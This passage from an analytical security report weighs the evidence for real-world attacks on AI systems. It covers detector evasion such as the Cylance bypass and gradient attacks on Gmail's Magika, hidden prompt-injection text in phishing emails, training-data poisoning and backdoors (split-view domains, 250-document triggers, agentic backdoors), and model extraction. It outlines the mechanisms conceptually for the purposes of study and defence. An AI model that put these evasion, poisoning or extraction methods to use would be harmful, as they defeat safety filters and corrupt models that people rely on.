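|---|---|---|
| Attacks (A) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share noticed (d) | 20% | 30% |
| Share of those made public (p) | 10% | 15% |
| Entries per published attack (k) | 1 | 1.33 |
| **Entries (R)** | **20** | **60** |
| AI systems in use | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Attacks per 100 systems | 10 | 5 |

Entries triple although the number of attacks stays the same. Because the number of systems doubles, the average system is attacked half as often. Entries could also drop while attacks increased, because d would fall if attackers found methods that operators were less able to notice.

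Each of these factors varies in practice. Practitioners could not say how likely they were to notice an attack, so nobody has a good estimate of d. News coverage affects p, and a stolen White House account is much more likely to make the news than a fooled spam filter. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) also shows interest moving between subjects, with some of its 14 themes gaining share of the coverage while others declined or came and went.

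Duplicate entries raise k. The OECD adds articles to an existing event for four days and says later ones are likely to become a separate event, so a story with a long court case may produce several entries. On 4 December 2026, its monitor had two entries about the same fall in the price of Bitcoin, which news reports attributed to fears that AI would break Bitcoin's cryptography. Adding together counts from several databases makes the duplication worse, because AVID's software can import MITRE's case studies and CVE records.

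The formula leaves out entries that involve no attack, and whether a database includes these depends on how it defines an incident. A database that accepts hazards, failures and test results can grow quickly even if A is zero. *Position* defined an AI security incident broadly enough to cover systems that were only "potentially affected", and noted that this would include vulnerabilities and test results.

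Statisticians can sometimes estimate how many cases are missing by comparing two lists. If one list has 40 attacks, another has 30 and 12 appear on both, the first list includes 40% of the attacks on the second. If it also includes 40% of all attacks, there were about 100 in total. The method assumes that appearing on one list doesn't make an attack more likely to appear on the other. Databases that draw on the same news stories violate this assumption, which makes the estimate too low.

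Something close to the numerical example has happened with ordinary software. An international forum of security teams expects about 66,000 new CVEs in 2026, more than it first projected, mainly because AI tools now search for faults on their own, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). Yet attackers exploited only about 200 CVEs within 31 days of publication, compared with 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025, The Next Web reports.

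The same article follows one set of findings from discovery to exploitation. Anthropic announced that its model Claude had identified 23,019 possible software faults. Anthropic's public ledger has 1,611 entries, of which 126 became published CVEs. The security company VulnCheck could confirm that attackers had exploited only one. More may follow, and some exploitation may have gone unnoticed, but using the number of findings to estimate attacks would have overstated them by several orders of magnitude.

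A common reporting format could reduce duplicates and make definitions consistent, and a duty to report might raise p, the share of detected incidents that are reported. To estimate d, the share of attacks that are detected, researchers could stage attacks on a company with its consent and count how many its staff noticed. Someone would still have to count the AI systems in use.

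## Evasion of malware and phishing detectors in use

Phishing filters and antivirus programs face attackers who do it for money every day. If criminals use the evasion methods in research papers, attacks on these products should show signs of them. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) examined phishing pages that had confused a commercial detector. It found blurred logos, cropped images and misspelled words, but no clear sign of the calculated changes that most papers study.

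### What computing a gradient involves

A detector turns an input x into a score f(x, w), such as a number from 0 to 1 for how likely a web page is to be phishing. The gradient lists, for each part of the input, the rate at which the score would change if the attacker changed that part slightly.

Suppose an input has three parts, a, b and c, and the gradient is (0.5, 0.1, −0.4). To lower the score, the attacker should reduce a and b and increase c. A common rule for each step is

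x_new = x − α × sign(gradient)

where α is the size of the step and "sign" keeps only the direction of each number. With α = 0.1, the score falls by about 0.05 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.1. The attacker then recomputes the gradient, because it changes as x changes, and repeats the step until the score is low enough to pass. In a file, where a byte can't change by a tenth, the attacker uses the gradient to shortlist promising replacement bytes and then tries them.

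An attacker needs the model's parameters to compute an exact gradient. Without them, the attacker has to estimate it from the system's replies, which may be unhelpful. Facebook, for example, checks a post for signs of automation, then for a fake or stolen account, then for unusual behaviour, and only then for forbidden content. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Facebook's parent company, Meta, a spammer typically can't tell which layer caught a post. Facebook may also respond differently to the same post on different occasions.

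### Phishing pages that confused a detector

The researchers first searched the AI Incident Database, which then held over 1,600 reports. The term "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. They then turned to a security company whose detector combined several image classifiers for separate tasks, such as recognising a logo or finding a login form. The detector sent pages to human analysts when its classification was uncertain.

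In July 2022 there were 9,174 such pages. Two of the researchers searched the screenshots for possible adversarial examples and stopped when they had 100, after about 4,600 pages. Roughly 2% of the pages they reviewed therefore looked like deliberate evasion. The others had confused the detector for different reasons, such as a new logo missing from its training data.

| Technique | Pages, out of 100 |
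|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Multiple forms or images | 10 |
| Background patterns | 8 |
| Disguised login wording | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages combined techniques. Many of the changes interfere with software that reads text in images, a tactic phishers have used for decades.

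This puts simple evasion of phishing detectors at the third grade of evidence, use by real attackers. The study does not reach the fourth grade because it did not track whether the pages had any victims. The pages were also not confirmed misses, since the detector had flagged them for further review.

The study is much weaker evidence that phishers never compute gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out that some do, because a calculated change and a good guess can look alike. The way pages were chosen also makes calculated changes harder to find. A highly successful adversarial example would get a confident "safe" score and never reach the analysts, and people choosing pages by eye could overlook a change too faint to see.

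However, phishers had little information from which to calculate an attack. To learn the detector's verdict, they would have had to subscribe to the product, visit their own page and wait to see whether it appeared on a blocklist. Later statements that nobody has caught an attacker using gradients add little evidence. For example, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes this statement about network intrusion detectors, but relies on earlier work led by Apruzzese.

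### The Cylance bypass

In July 2019, the Australian security company Skylight Cyber published a method for getting malware past BlackBerry's antivirus product CylancePROTECT. The product scored each file from −1,000 (malicious) to +1,000 (benign), using about 7,000 features, many of which depended on text in the file. The researchers found that text from one legitimate program pushed the score strongly towards benign, so they added it to the end of malicious files. The score of one hacking tool rose from −852 to 999. Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) reports that the method worked on all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384.

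The researchers had the whole model on their own computer, which is about as much access as an attacker can have. Even so, they read the program's code, guessed where the model might be biased and tried the simplest attack they could think of, without computing a gradient.

Skylight's researchers also published the bypass without warning Cylance. TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* reports that they didn't consider it a software vulnerability. Cylance learned of the flaw on 18 July, the day of publication, and had a fix three days later. BlackBerry (2019) said the fix added checks for tampering and a model that detects when certain features carry too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. It disputed Skylight's claim of a "universal" bypass, saying that the method defeated only one of the product's defences, and only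 in certain circumstances.

On 1 August, the CERT Coordination Center, a US centre that publishes notes on vulnerabilities, issued *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). The note gives two success rates for this bypass, about 85% as reported and 50% in Cylance's internal tests, and describes the effort required as low in either case. It lists no CVE identifier. Its CVSS score is 0, but the ratings that make up the score are blank, so the zero is not a judgement that the fault is harmless.

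It is harder to say how complete the repair was. BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019), dated 6 September, reports that the testing firm SE Labs had tried similar changes at BlackBerry's request, and that the updated CylancePROTECT caught every one. A day later, Skylight Cyber wrote that the bypass still worked on the home edition and that it could not check the business edition. Both statements can be true because they concern different products. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the published method but thought the remaining features almost certainly allowed other methods.

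This is second-grade evidence because it is a demonstration on a deployed system. The centre warned that unsophisticated attackers could use the method, but neither the centre nor BlackBerry reported that any had done so.

### A gradient attack on Gmail

Researchers have since shown that attacks using gradients can work against a malware detector in daily use. Gmail checks an attachment for known malware, identifies its file type, and then sends it to a scanner for that type. A neural network called Magika does part of the file-type identification. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, made Magika misidentify malicious files in 90% of cases by changing just 13 bytes. A malicious PDF might then go to a scanner built for Windows programs, which is less likely to recognise it.

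The 90% figure is the success rate for fooling Magika. The researchers, who worked at Google and Google DeepMind, evaded the whole pipeline only as a proof of concept. They had Gmail's permission and sent the malware only to themselves.

They could compute exact gradients because Google had published Magika and Gmail was using the same parameters. Such access is unusual: very few of the practitioners whom Grosse and colleagues surveyed gave it to outsiders. Google had good reasons to publish a file-type tool, and its engineers didn't design Magika to resist attack. The tool became a security risk when Gmail relied on it to choose the scanner.

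Google has since deployed a hardened version, and a well-resourced attacker needs to change 50 bytes to succeed against it 20% of the time. Gradient-based evasion of a malware detector is therefore at the second grade. Nasr and colleagues also found a case where an attacker would have reason to choose this method, because fooling the small model that sorts files was easier than disguising malware from the specialised scanner.

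### Altered road signs

Physical adversarial examples have had much more publicity than altered malware. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports what it calls the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. Printed signs consistently fooled a production car's sign recognition in real driving conditions.

A broader test gave weaker results. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, reproduced three published methods for hiding a sign from a car's software. They designed stickers using two publicly available models and tried them on four recent car models, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the US. They tested 30 combinations of method, design model, car and sign, with three attempts at each. Every attempt failed in 28 combinations and succeeded in the other two,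 both of which involved the same car's detection of stop signs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests of transferring attacks between research models.

Wang and colleagues think one major reason is the cars' memory. Three of the four cars stored a sign after detecting it for as little as one second, and kept it stored until they had driven past. To hide a sign from such a car, the attack has to work at every moment when the car might detect it. Suppose there are ten such moments and the attack has a 90% chance of working at each, independently of the others. The chance of hiding the sign throughout is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. An attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there needs to succeed only once. Even with a 10% chance at each moment, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

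Memory can't be the whole explanation, though. The car the stickers fooled was one of the three with this kind of memory, while the car without such memory resisted all six attacks on it. The stickers may have worked poorly on models they weren't designed for. The tests also took place on sunny afternoons at 5 miles per hour, so they provide little evidence about rain, darkness or normal traffic.

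Altered signs are therefore at the second grade, for particular cars and signs. Evidence of criminal use is much thinner. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) discuss four cases from MITRE's catalogue to see how evasion works outside the laboratory. Security researchers carried out three of them, and criminals carried out the fourth, the Chinese tax fraud. The criminals bypassed the camera, so they never had to make a physical object that would fool one, and the case provides little evidence about stickers on signs.

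Motive probably also matters. A phisher earns money when a filter fails, but it is less obvious who would profit from a car missing a stop sign. Someone who wanted to cause a crash could instead remove or cover the sign, which would deceive human drivers too.

### Hidden text for language models

Some email filters now use language models, and phishers have begun to write emails meant to deceive those models. According to SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners*, the security company StrongestLayer found an email, sent on 6 September 2025, that posed as an invoice from Booking.com and contained hidden text telling any "LLM" to classify it as benign.

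Direct instructions like these seem to be rare. Bertiger and Wescott, of the email security company Sublime, put them at less than 1% of what they see. More often, the hidden text is harmless and meant to make the whole message look ordinary. One phishing email contained a sportswear newsletter in a font of size zero, and another contained a passage from a romance novel in almost the same colour as the background. Bertiger and Wescott call this indirect prompt injection, but the text gives no instructions, so "evasion" fits better. The technique is much like the Cylance bypass, where harmless text outweighed the signs of malware.

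*Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026) describes a later, more elaborate campaign. The emails contained extra text that imitated browser data and an AI assistant's private notes, apparently so that a model would mistake the attacker's words for its own. Sublime's software flagged these emails, as it had the two earlier ones.

These examples are evidence that real attackers try to evade detectors, but not that they succeed. Wescott told IT Brew that the company had not seen the hidden-text method work, although it had found a few dozen unique cases in one week. Sublime sells the product that caught the emails and can publish only what it notices, so its examples can't provide a success rate.

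Counting these attacks is also difficult. Microsoft (2026) searched emails for instructions hidden in invisible characters. Its first search also matched the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which contain the same characters. After Microsoft refined the search, matches rose sharply on 9 February 2026. The messages behind the rise were finance-themed phishing emails that used the characters to get past filters and contained no instructions for an AI system. Counting every match as prompt injection would have wrongly shown a surge in prompt injection.

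### Whether researchers study the wrong attacker

Eykholt and colleagues argue that many papers assume the attacker has far too much access and knowledge. One of their examples is a published attack on software that detects improper access to hospital records. The attacker is a nurse or doctor who has complete access to the detection model and knows much of the hospital's access log. Anyone with that much access would probably have an easier way to avoid detection.

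They also object that most papers ignore the possibility that defenders will notice an attack being prepared. In their own experiment on a small image classifier, a simple monitor that looked for series of nearly identical queries caught 93 of 100 gradient-based attacks. When the attacker sent 35 rounds of harmless queries between the suspicious ones, the monitor still caught 75. Longer gaps defeated it almost completely, but they make an attack slower and more expensive. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) similarly argues that defenders can handle much of the risk with existing measures outside the model.

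Research on attacks against AI systems also rarely deals with malware or phishing detectors. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. They found that 63% ran their tests on images and only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection. Just 20% included experiments on real machine-learning systems. Work with this emphasis probably gives a poor picture of how criminals evade detectors.

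A method that few criminals use today can still become useful to them. Phishers have little reason to compute an evasion while a blurred logo is enough, but each repair to a detector gives them more reason to. The Cylance patch removed the features that were easiest to manipulate, so the next attacker would have to work harder. In the Gmail case, a strong scanner gave attackers a reason to target the weaker model in front of it.

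How soon this happens depends on attackers' costs, of which the calculation may be a small part. In a public exchange in July 2022, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued that the expensive part is building a tool that produces varied attacks with no recognisable pattern. He bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within a few hours if someone used them on a large scale. The researcher Battista Biggio replied that testing for blind spots was still worthwhile because it makes attacks harder. Apruzzese and colleagues thought the two had different attackers in mind. Sophos has to stop mass campaigns, which give it many samples to learn from. The attackers in papers tend to be subtle, and one who needs to get only a single file into one company may never provide a second sample.

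An evasion contest in 2021 showed how skill can replace computation. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages to evade seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams fully succeeded. One person did it in 12 days with 608 queries, using knowledge of how web pages work, while another team sent 9,982 queries, probably with automated tools. If automation becomes cheaper than expertise, criminals could switch to it even if detectors do not improve.

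The evidence supports giving simple evasion priority, since attackers are known to use it. It doesn't justify treating calculated evasion as harmless, because the available records are biased towards failed attempts. Analysts see the pages that a detector classified with low confidence, and vendors publish the emails they caught. A company could reduce this bias by having people check a random sample of the messages that its filter passed with high confidence. That would help estimate how much evasion succeeds, although it often wouldn't show whether the attacker had calculated the change or guessed it.

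## Data poisoning: from web-scale feasibility to evidence of use

Data poisoning requires an attacker to get material into the training data before the model is trained, so it is slower than evading a filter, where an attacker who fails can try again at once. Hundreds of papers assume that the attacker has already done this and study the effects. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) investigated whether an outsider could do it. They found that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two popular datasets. They looked for signs that somebody had already used the method and found none.

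### Datasets that change after somebody checks them

Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions. LAION-5B, for example, lists five billion images that would take up several hundred terabytes, and distributing copies would also raise privacy and copyright problems. The maintainer therefore publishes only the list, and each user downloads the images from the original websites. The maintainer may have checked an image in 2021, but a user who downloads the dataset in 2023 gets whatever the address returns then.

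Website owners rent their domain names and sometimes stop paying. Anyone can then buy the name and put a different image at the old address. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning. The attacker can't change the captions, which are part of the published list, but can buy domains whose captions suit the attack.

In 2022, the researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets to see which had expired and were for sale. The table gives their results for five of the ten. The values in the last column are minimums.

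| Dataset (year of release) | Images | On expired domains | Controllable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (2010) | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| Conceptual 12M (2021) | 12 million | 1.19% | 0.12% |
| LAION-400M (2021) | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M (2022) | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en (2022) | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% |

Older datasets tend to be more exposed, but new ones are vulnerable too. COYO-700M's maintainers took nearly a year to collect it, and on the day they released it, an attacker could already have bought 0.1% of its images for under $1,000. For LAION-400M, $60 would have bought 0.01% of the images, or about 41,000.

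Buying domains works as an attack only if people still download the dataset. To check whether they do, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests, returning a "not found" error instead of an image. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. This is probably an underestimate, because they counted a download only if a single internet address had requested at least 90% of the images on their domains.

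To test the effect, the researchers replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image in 60% of trials. In a second test, it made a filter for sexual content flag a chosen harmless image more than 90% of the time. The researchers tested the route to the data on real datasets and the effect on their own model, but they never poisoned a system in use. This is first-grade evidence, although the route is better documented than in most such work.

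Their other attack concerned Wikipedia, whose editors usually undo vandalism within minutes. Developers train on periodic snapshots of the site, and the software that makes them visits articles in a known order. The researchers could predict when it would reach an article, mostly to within about 30 minutes. An edit made shortly before then can stay in the snapshot even after an editor reverses it on the live site. The researchers estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles in a snapshot, with a median of 8.2% for the other languages they studied. They made no edits themselves, and they expect bans and editing limits would keep a real attacker well below these figures.

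### What the maintainers repaired

The remedy for split-view poisoning is a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. If anything in the file changes, so does the hash. The maintainer publishes a hash for each image, and the user's software discards any image that no longer matches. After Carlini and colleagues reported the problem, the maintainers of six of the ten datasets added hashes. The researchers also added an option to check hashes to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged.

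Checking hashes can discard many harmless images, because websites often resize and recompress their pictures. Of the 3.3 million images in an older dataset, Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. A strict check would therefore discard 1.8 million images, nearly all of them presumably harmless. Hashes also don't help if an image was already malicious when the maintainer calculated its hash. Three large datasets released after the paper's first version did not include hashes.

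The researchers proposed that Wikipedia visit articles in random order when making a snapshot, or hold each snapshot for a day so that it could include editors' corrections. They estimated that extending the delay from five minutes to a day would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%.

### 250 documents

Whether control of 0.01% of a dataset is enough to poison a model depends on how much poisoned data the attack needs. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reported the largest experiment on this question up to that time. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 language models from scratch, each with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained the larger models on more text, as is usual, using about 20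 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter.

The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. They wanted to create a harmless backdoor that would make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

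Earlier work had usually expressed the attacker's power as a percentage of the training data, often 0.1%, rather than as a number of documents. Poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens. An attacker who must supply 0.1% of a dataset of T tokens needs 0.001 × T / 1,680 documents, so the requirement grows in proportion to the dataset, whereas a fixed count does not.

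| Model size | Training tokens (T) | Documents in 0.1% of the data | 250 documents as a share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 24,000 | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 83,000 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 155,000 | 0.00016% |

If attackers need a fixed number of poisoned documents rather than a fixed percentage of the training data, poisoning gets easier as datasets grow. Suppose that an attacker controls one in every 100 million web pages. A developer who collects 10 billion pages gets 100 poisoned ones, which is too few for the attack to work, but a developer who collects 50 billion gets 500, which is more than enough. If attackers needed a fixed percentage, growth in training data would protect developers, because few people could plant 155,000 documents unnoticed.

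The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. Souly and colleagues used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. GPT-3.5 Turbo was a commercial product, so this result comes close to the second grade of evidence, but the researchers poisoned only their own copy.

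Other findings are mostly consistent with this. In *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) found that a small, constant number of examples could plant a backdoor in a classifier that screens for unsafe content. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* compared 24 models of up to 72 billion parameters and found the larger ones more susceptible to poisoned fine-tuning data.

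There is at least one apparent exception, an attack on a model's opinions that *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes as depending on the percentage of poisoned examples. Its evidence is that 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 with 6,000. That comparison alone doesn't settle the matter, since 2,000 may already have been more than enough, but it is a reason not to assume that 250, or any constant number, applies to every kind of poisoning.

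### Harmful behaviour and later training

Gibberish is about the easiest output a model could learn to produce in response to a trigger, and Anthropic limits the result in its summary to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models.

A bigger gap is that developers train a model further after this first stage, called pretraining, before they release it. The later training teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and it may remove a backdoor. Souly and colleagues tested a simplified version of it on their German-language backdoors. About 100 corrective examples cut the success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and almost to zero in a smaller open model. The researchers say they have not shown an attack that survives realistic later training.

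A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a backdoor planted during pretraining can survive later training on clean data. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that issue commands on a computer. In the most successful version of the attack, the largest agent produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test requests containing the trigger, compared with 13.1% for the smallest agent. With a different type of trigger, the largest agent's figure was only 10.5%.

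These experiments used about 500,000 poisoned documents, 2,000 times as many as the gibberish attack. When the team cut this to 2,500 in a single training run, using the less successful type of trigger, the rate fell from 20.0% to 1.4%. A harmful action that survives later training therefore seems to require many more than 250 documents, at least in models this small. Because every model trained on the same amount of text, the results don't show whether the harmful backdoor needs a fixed number or a fixed percentage of poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues credit the 2025 study with showing that backdoors survive later training, which contradicts the study's own text.

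Later training can protect a model from earlier poisoning only if the later data is clean. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor, planted during fine-tuning, that made models comply with harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples, or 90 of 4,500, gave a success rate above 90%. Further training on clean preference data, which shows which of two answers people prefer, brought the rate close to zero. When the preference data was also poisoned, the attack worked again. In one version, poisoning either stage alone had little effect, but poisoning both succeeded. A company that tests each supplier's data separately could therefore miss the attack.

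### Clean data that strengthens a backdoor

In all this work, clean data either weakens the poison or makes little difference. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases where the poison needs clean data to work.

Researchers told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but earlier research had shown that a model can pick up another's traits from such data if both started as the same model. A fresh copy trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the trained copy answered in German 72% of the time when a message mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training on 100,000 of the Michael lists alone produced German answers at most 4% of the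 time.

The explanation they propose is that, in the poisoned examples, the number task and the name Michael always occur together. The model can attribute the German to either, and training favours the task, which is the more prominent feature. Clean examples contain the task without the German, so they rule it out and leave the name. In their simple statistical model, the strength of the backdoor is

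L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q, from 0 to 1, is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the German to the task and to the name. With a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean lists gives 1/(1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or about 76%. The researchers chose the constants to illustrate the idea, so the fit with the experiment is not independent evidence for it.

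The effect doesn't depend on number lists. When an image classifier's training data included 500 digits with a white patch and a false label of "7", the patch had little effect, and the classifier labelled 9.8% of patched digits that weren't 7s as a 7. After the researchers added 9,000 clean digits to the training data, that rose to 60.5%.

Clarke and colleagues tested only small models, mostly with a light form of fine-tuning, and in one model a large enough amount of poison worked without any clean data. It is too early to assume that their results hold for pretraining. Still, a developer who tests a batch of data by training a model on it alone could find no backdoor, then create one by mixing the batch with clean data.

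### Who has poisoned anything

The search by Carlini and colleagues is the most direct evidence on poisoning through public web data, and it found no sign of an attack. They looked for domains that had changed owners and now returned different images. In Conceptual Captions they found one, which belonged to a speculator showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, about 183 million images had changed, and the researchers inspected a sample of a few thousand domains without finding anything malicious. The search ended in 2022 and could easily have missed an attacker who had bought a handful of small domains.

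Some people now poison public sources openly. Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, asks website owners to hide links to faulty code in their pages so that AI companies will collect it. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reported that it was unclear how many people would join or whether companies could filter the material out. The 250-document result is a poor guide to the project's chances because those documents taught a model only one response to one trigger. Poison Fountain aims to make models worse in general, which probably takes far more material.

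A campaign on Reddit did have a visible effect. In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI search summary repeated a false story that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Schurter (2026), in *Suchmaschinen-KI behauptet, Trump sei an Tollwut gestorben*, describes this as deliberate sabotage by Reddit users who wanted to draw attention to problems with AI. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that the group r/poison, created in January, had 46,000 followers by August. AI search summaries generally draw on pages retrieved when somebody asks a question, so the false story probably reached the model as input, not as training data. If so, real attackers manipulated a system in use, which is third-grade evidence, but did not poison a model in the sense tested in the experiments.

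Some artists use software such as Nightshade to add faint disruptive patterns to their pictures before publishing them. The patterns are meant to corrupt what a model learns if a company collects the pictures without permission. This is data poisoning, even if one thinks the company is in the wrong. Because the artists are real users with their own motive, the practice arguably belongs in the third grade. However, artists rarely know which companies have collected their pictures, and it is unclear whether treated pictures have changed any commercial model.

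Malicious files on model-sharing sites are usually ordinary malware rather than evidence of poisoning. Sites such as Hugging Face let people upload trained models for others to use. Some model file formats can contain code that runs as soon as somebody opens the file, and criminals can use this to steal passwords or take over the computer. As with the malicious PyTorch package, the attack is in the packaging, and the model itself may or may not work. A scanner can look for such code, but it would not find a backdoor, which consists only of slightly altered parameters. A count of malicious files therefore measures only malware. Both dangers matter to the nearly half of practitioners in the later survey by Grosse and colleagues who started from somebody else's model.

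The better evidence of real poisoning concerns people who already had access. One participant's anonymous account of labellers sabotaging their employer's training data reaches the third grade. Tay, the chatbot that Twitter users turned abusive, comes closest to the fourth because the harm was public. But users could also tell Tay to repeat their words, so it is hard to say how much of the abuse it had learned. No comparable record exists for a trigger-based backdoor planted through web data. That attack remains at the first grade, although the experiments supporting it improve each year.

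### Why poisoning is hard to trace

The lack of cases is less reassuring because victims can't be expected to notice poisoning. On general benchmarks, Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5%, almost the same as the clean model's 58.3%, and a tester who doesn't know the trigger would find it only by chance. Poisoning without a trigger is more visible, but the wrong answers it produces could also come from bad labels, outdated pages or honest mistakes.

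The finished model contains no record of which example caused which behaviour, because training adjusts the same parameters in response to millions of examples. A company that notices something odd therefore has to go back to the data, which it may no longer have. If it downloaded images from a list of addresses, a new download will differ from the one it trained on. Most of the differences will be innocent, as with the 183 million changed images in LAION-400M. Smaller datasets often copy from larger ones, so the poison may also have passed through several datasets before it reached the company.

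A poisoned document may not look suspicious even to someone who reads it. A reader would find no German in Clarke and colleagues' lists of numbers, for example. Identifying the document also does not show who wrote it or why. A domain's new owner may be an attacker or a speculator, and a false sentence in an old Wikipedia snapshot may be an attack on AI or a prank. Some people cite this difficulty as a reason for AI to have its own reporting scheme.

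Developers can make an investigation possible by keeping an exact copy of the training data, with the source and download date of each item. They could then retrain a smaller model without the suspect items and see whether the behaviour disappears. This is expensive, and a backdoor that works in a large model may not appear in a small one. The test can also lead investigators to blame the wrong data. In the experiment with the number lists, removing the 100,000 clean examples would have made the German disappear, just as removing the poison would have.

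## Model extraction: from a research result to reported distillation campaigns

Model extraction requires only the ability to send a model queries and read its replies, which an attacker may have even without access to the training data. About 35% of the practitioners in the later survey by Grosse and colleagues gave outsiders this access. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used model extraction to recover a whole layer of parameters from two commercial OpenAI models for less than $20. Since then, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have reported that other companies query their models on a much larger scale to train rival models. Those campaigns copy a model's behaviour rather than its parameters, and most of the evidence about them comes from the companies making the complaint.

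### Why a model's scores reveal its width

A language model picks its next token by giving every token in its vocabulary a score. Most of the network is complicated, but the last step is a single multiplication. The earlier layers turn the prompt into a list of h numbers, the hidden vector g, and the final layer multiplies it by a fixed matrix W that has one row for each token:

z = W × g

The list of scores z is much longer than the hidden vector g. The first Llama models, for example, had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and hidden vectors of 4,096 to 8,192 numbers.

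Suppose a model has only five tokens, A to E, and a hidden vector of two numbers, (p, q). Its matrix W gives the scores A = p, B = q, C = p + q, D = 2p − q and E = p − q. An attacker sends three prompts and sees only the last column of this table.

| Prompt | Hidden vector | Scores for A, B, C, D, E |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | 1, 2, 3, 0, −1 |
| 2 | (3, 1) | 3, 1, 4, 5, 2 |
| 3 | (5, 0) | 5, 0, 5, 10, 5 |

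In every position, the third list is twice the second minus the first. This is because any pair of numbers is some mixture of (1, 2) and (3, 1), and multiplying it by W gives the same mixture of their score lists. However many prompts the attacker tries, at most two of the lists will be independent, so the hidden vector must have two numbers. With a real model, the attacker collects more than h lists, where h is the model's width, and finds h by counting how many are independent.

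Real scores contain rounding errors, so no list is an exact mixture of the others. The researchers calculated how much the lists varied in each independent direction and looked for the point where the variation dropped to almost nothing. They tested this method on six open models, whose widths are public, and came within 1 of the correct width for five of them. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768 but effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

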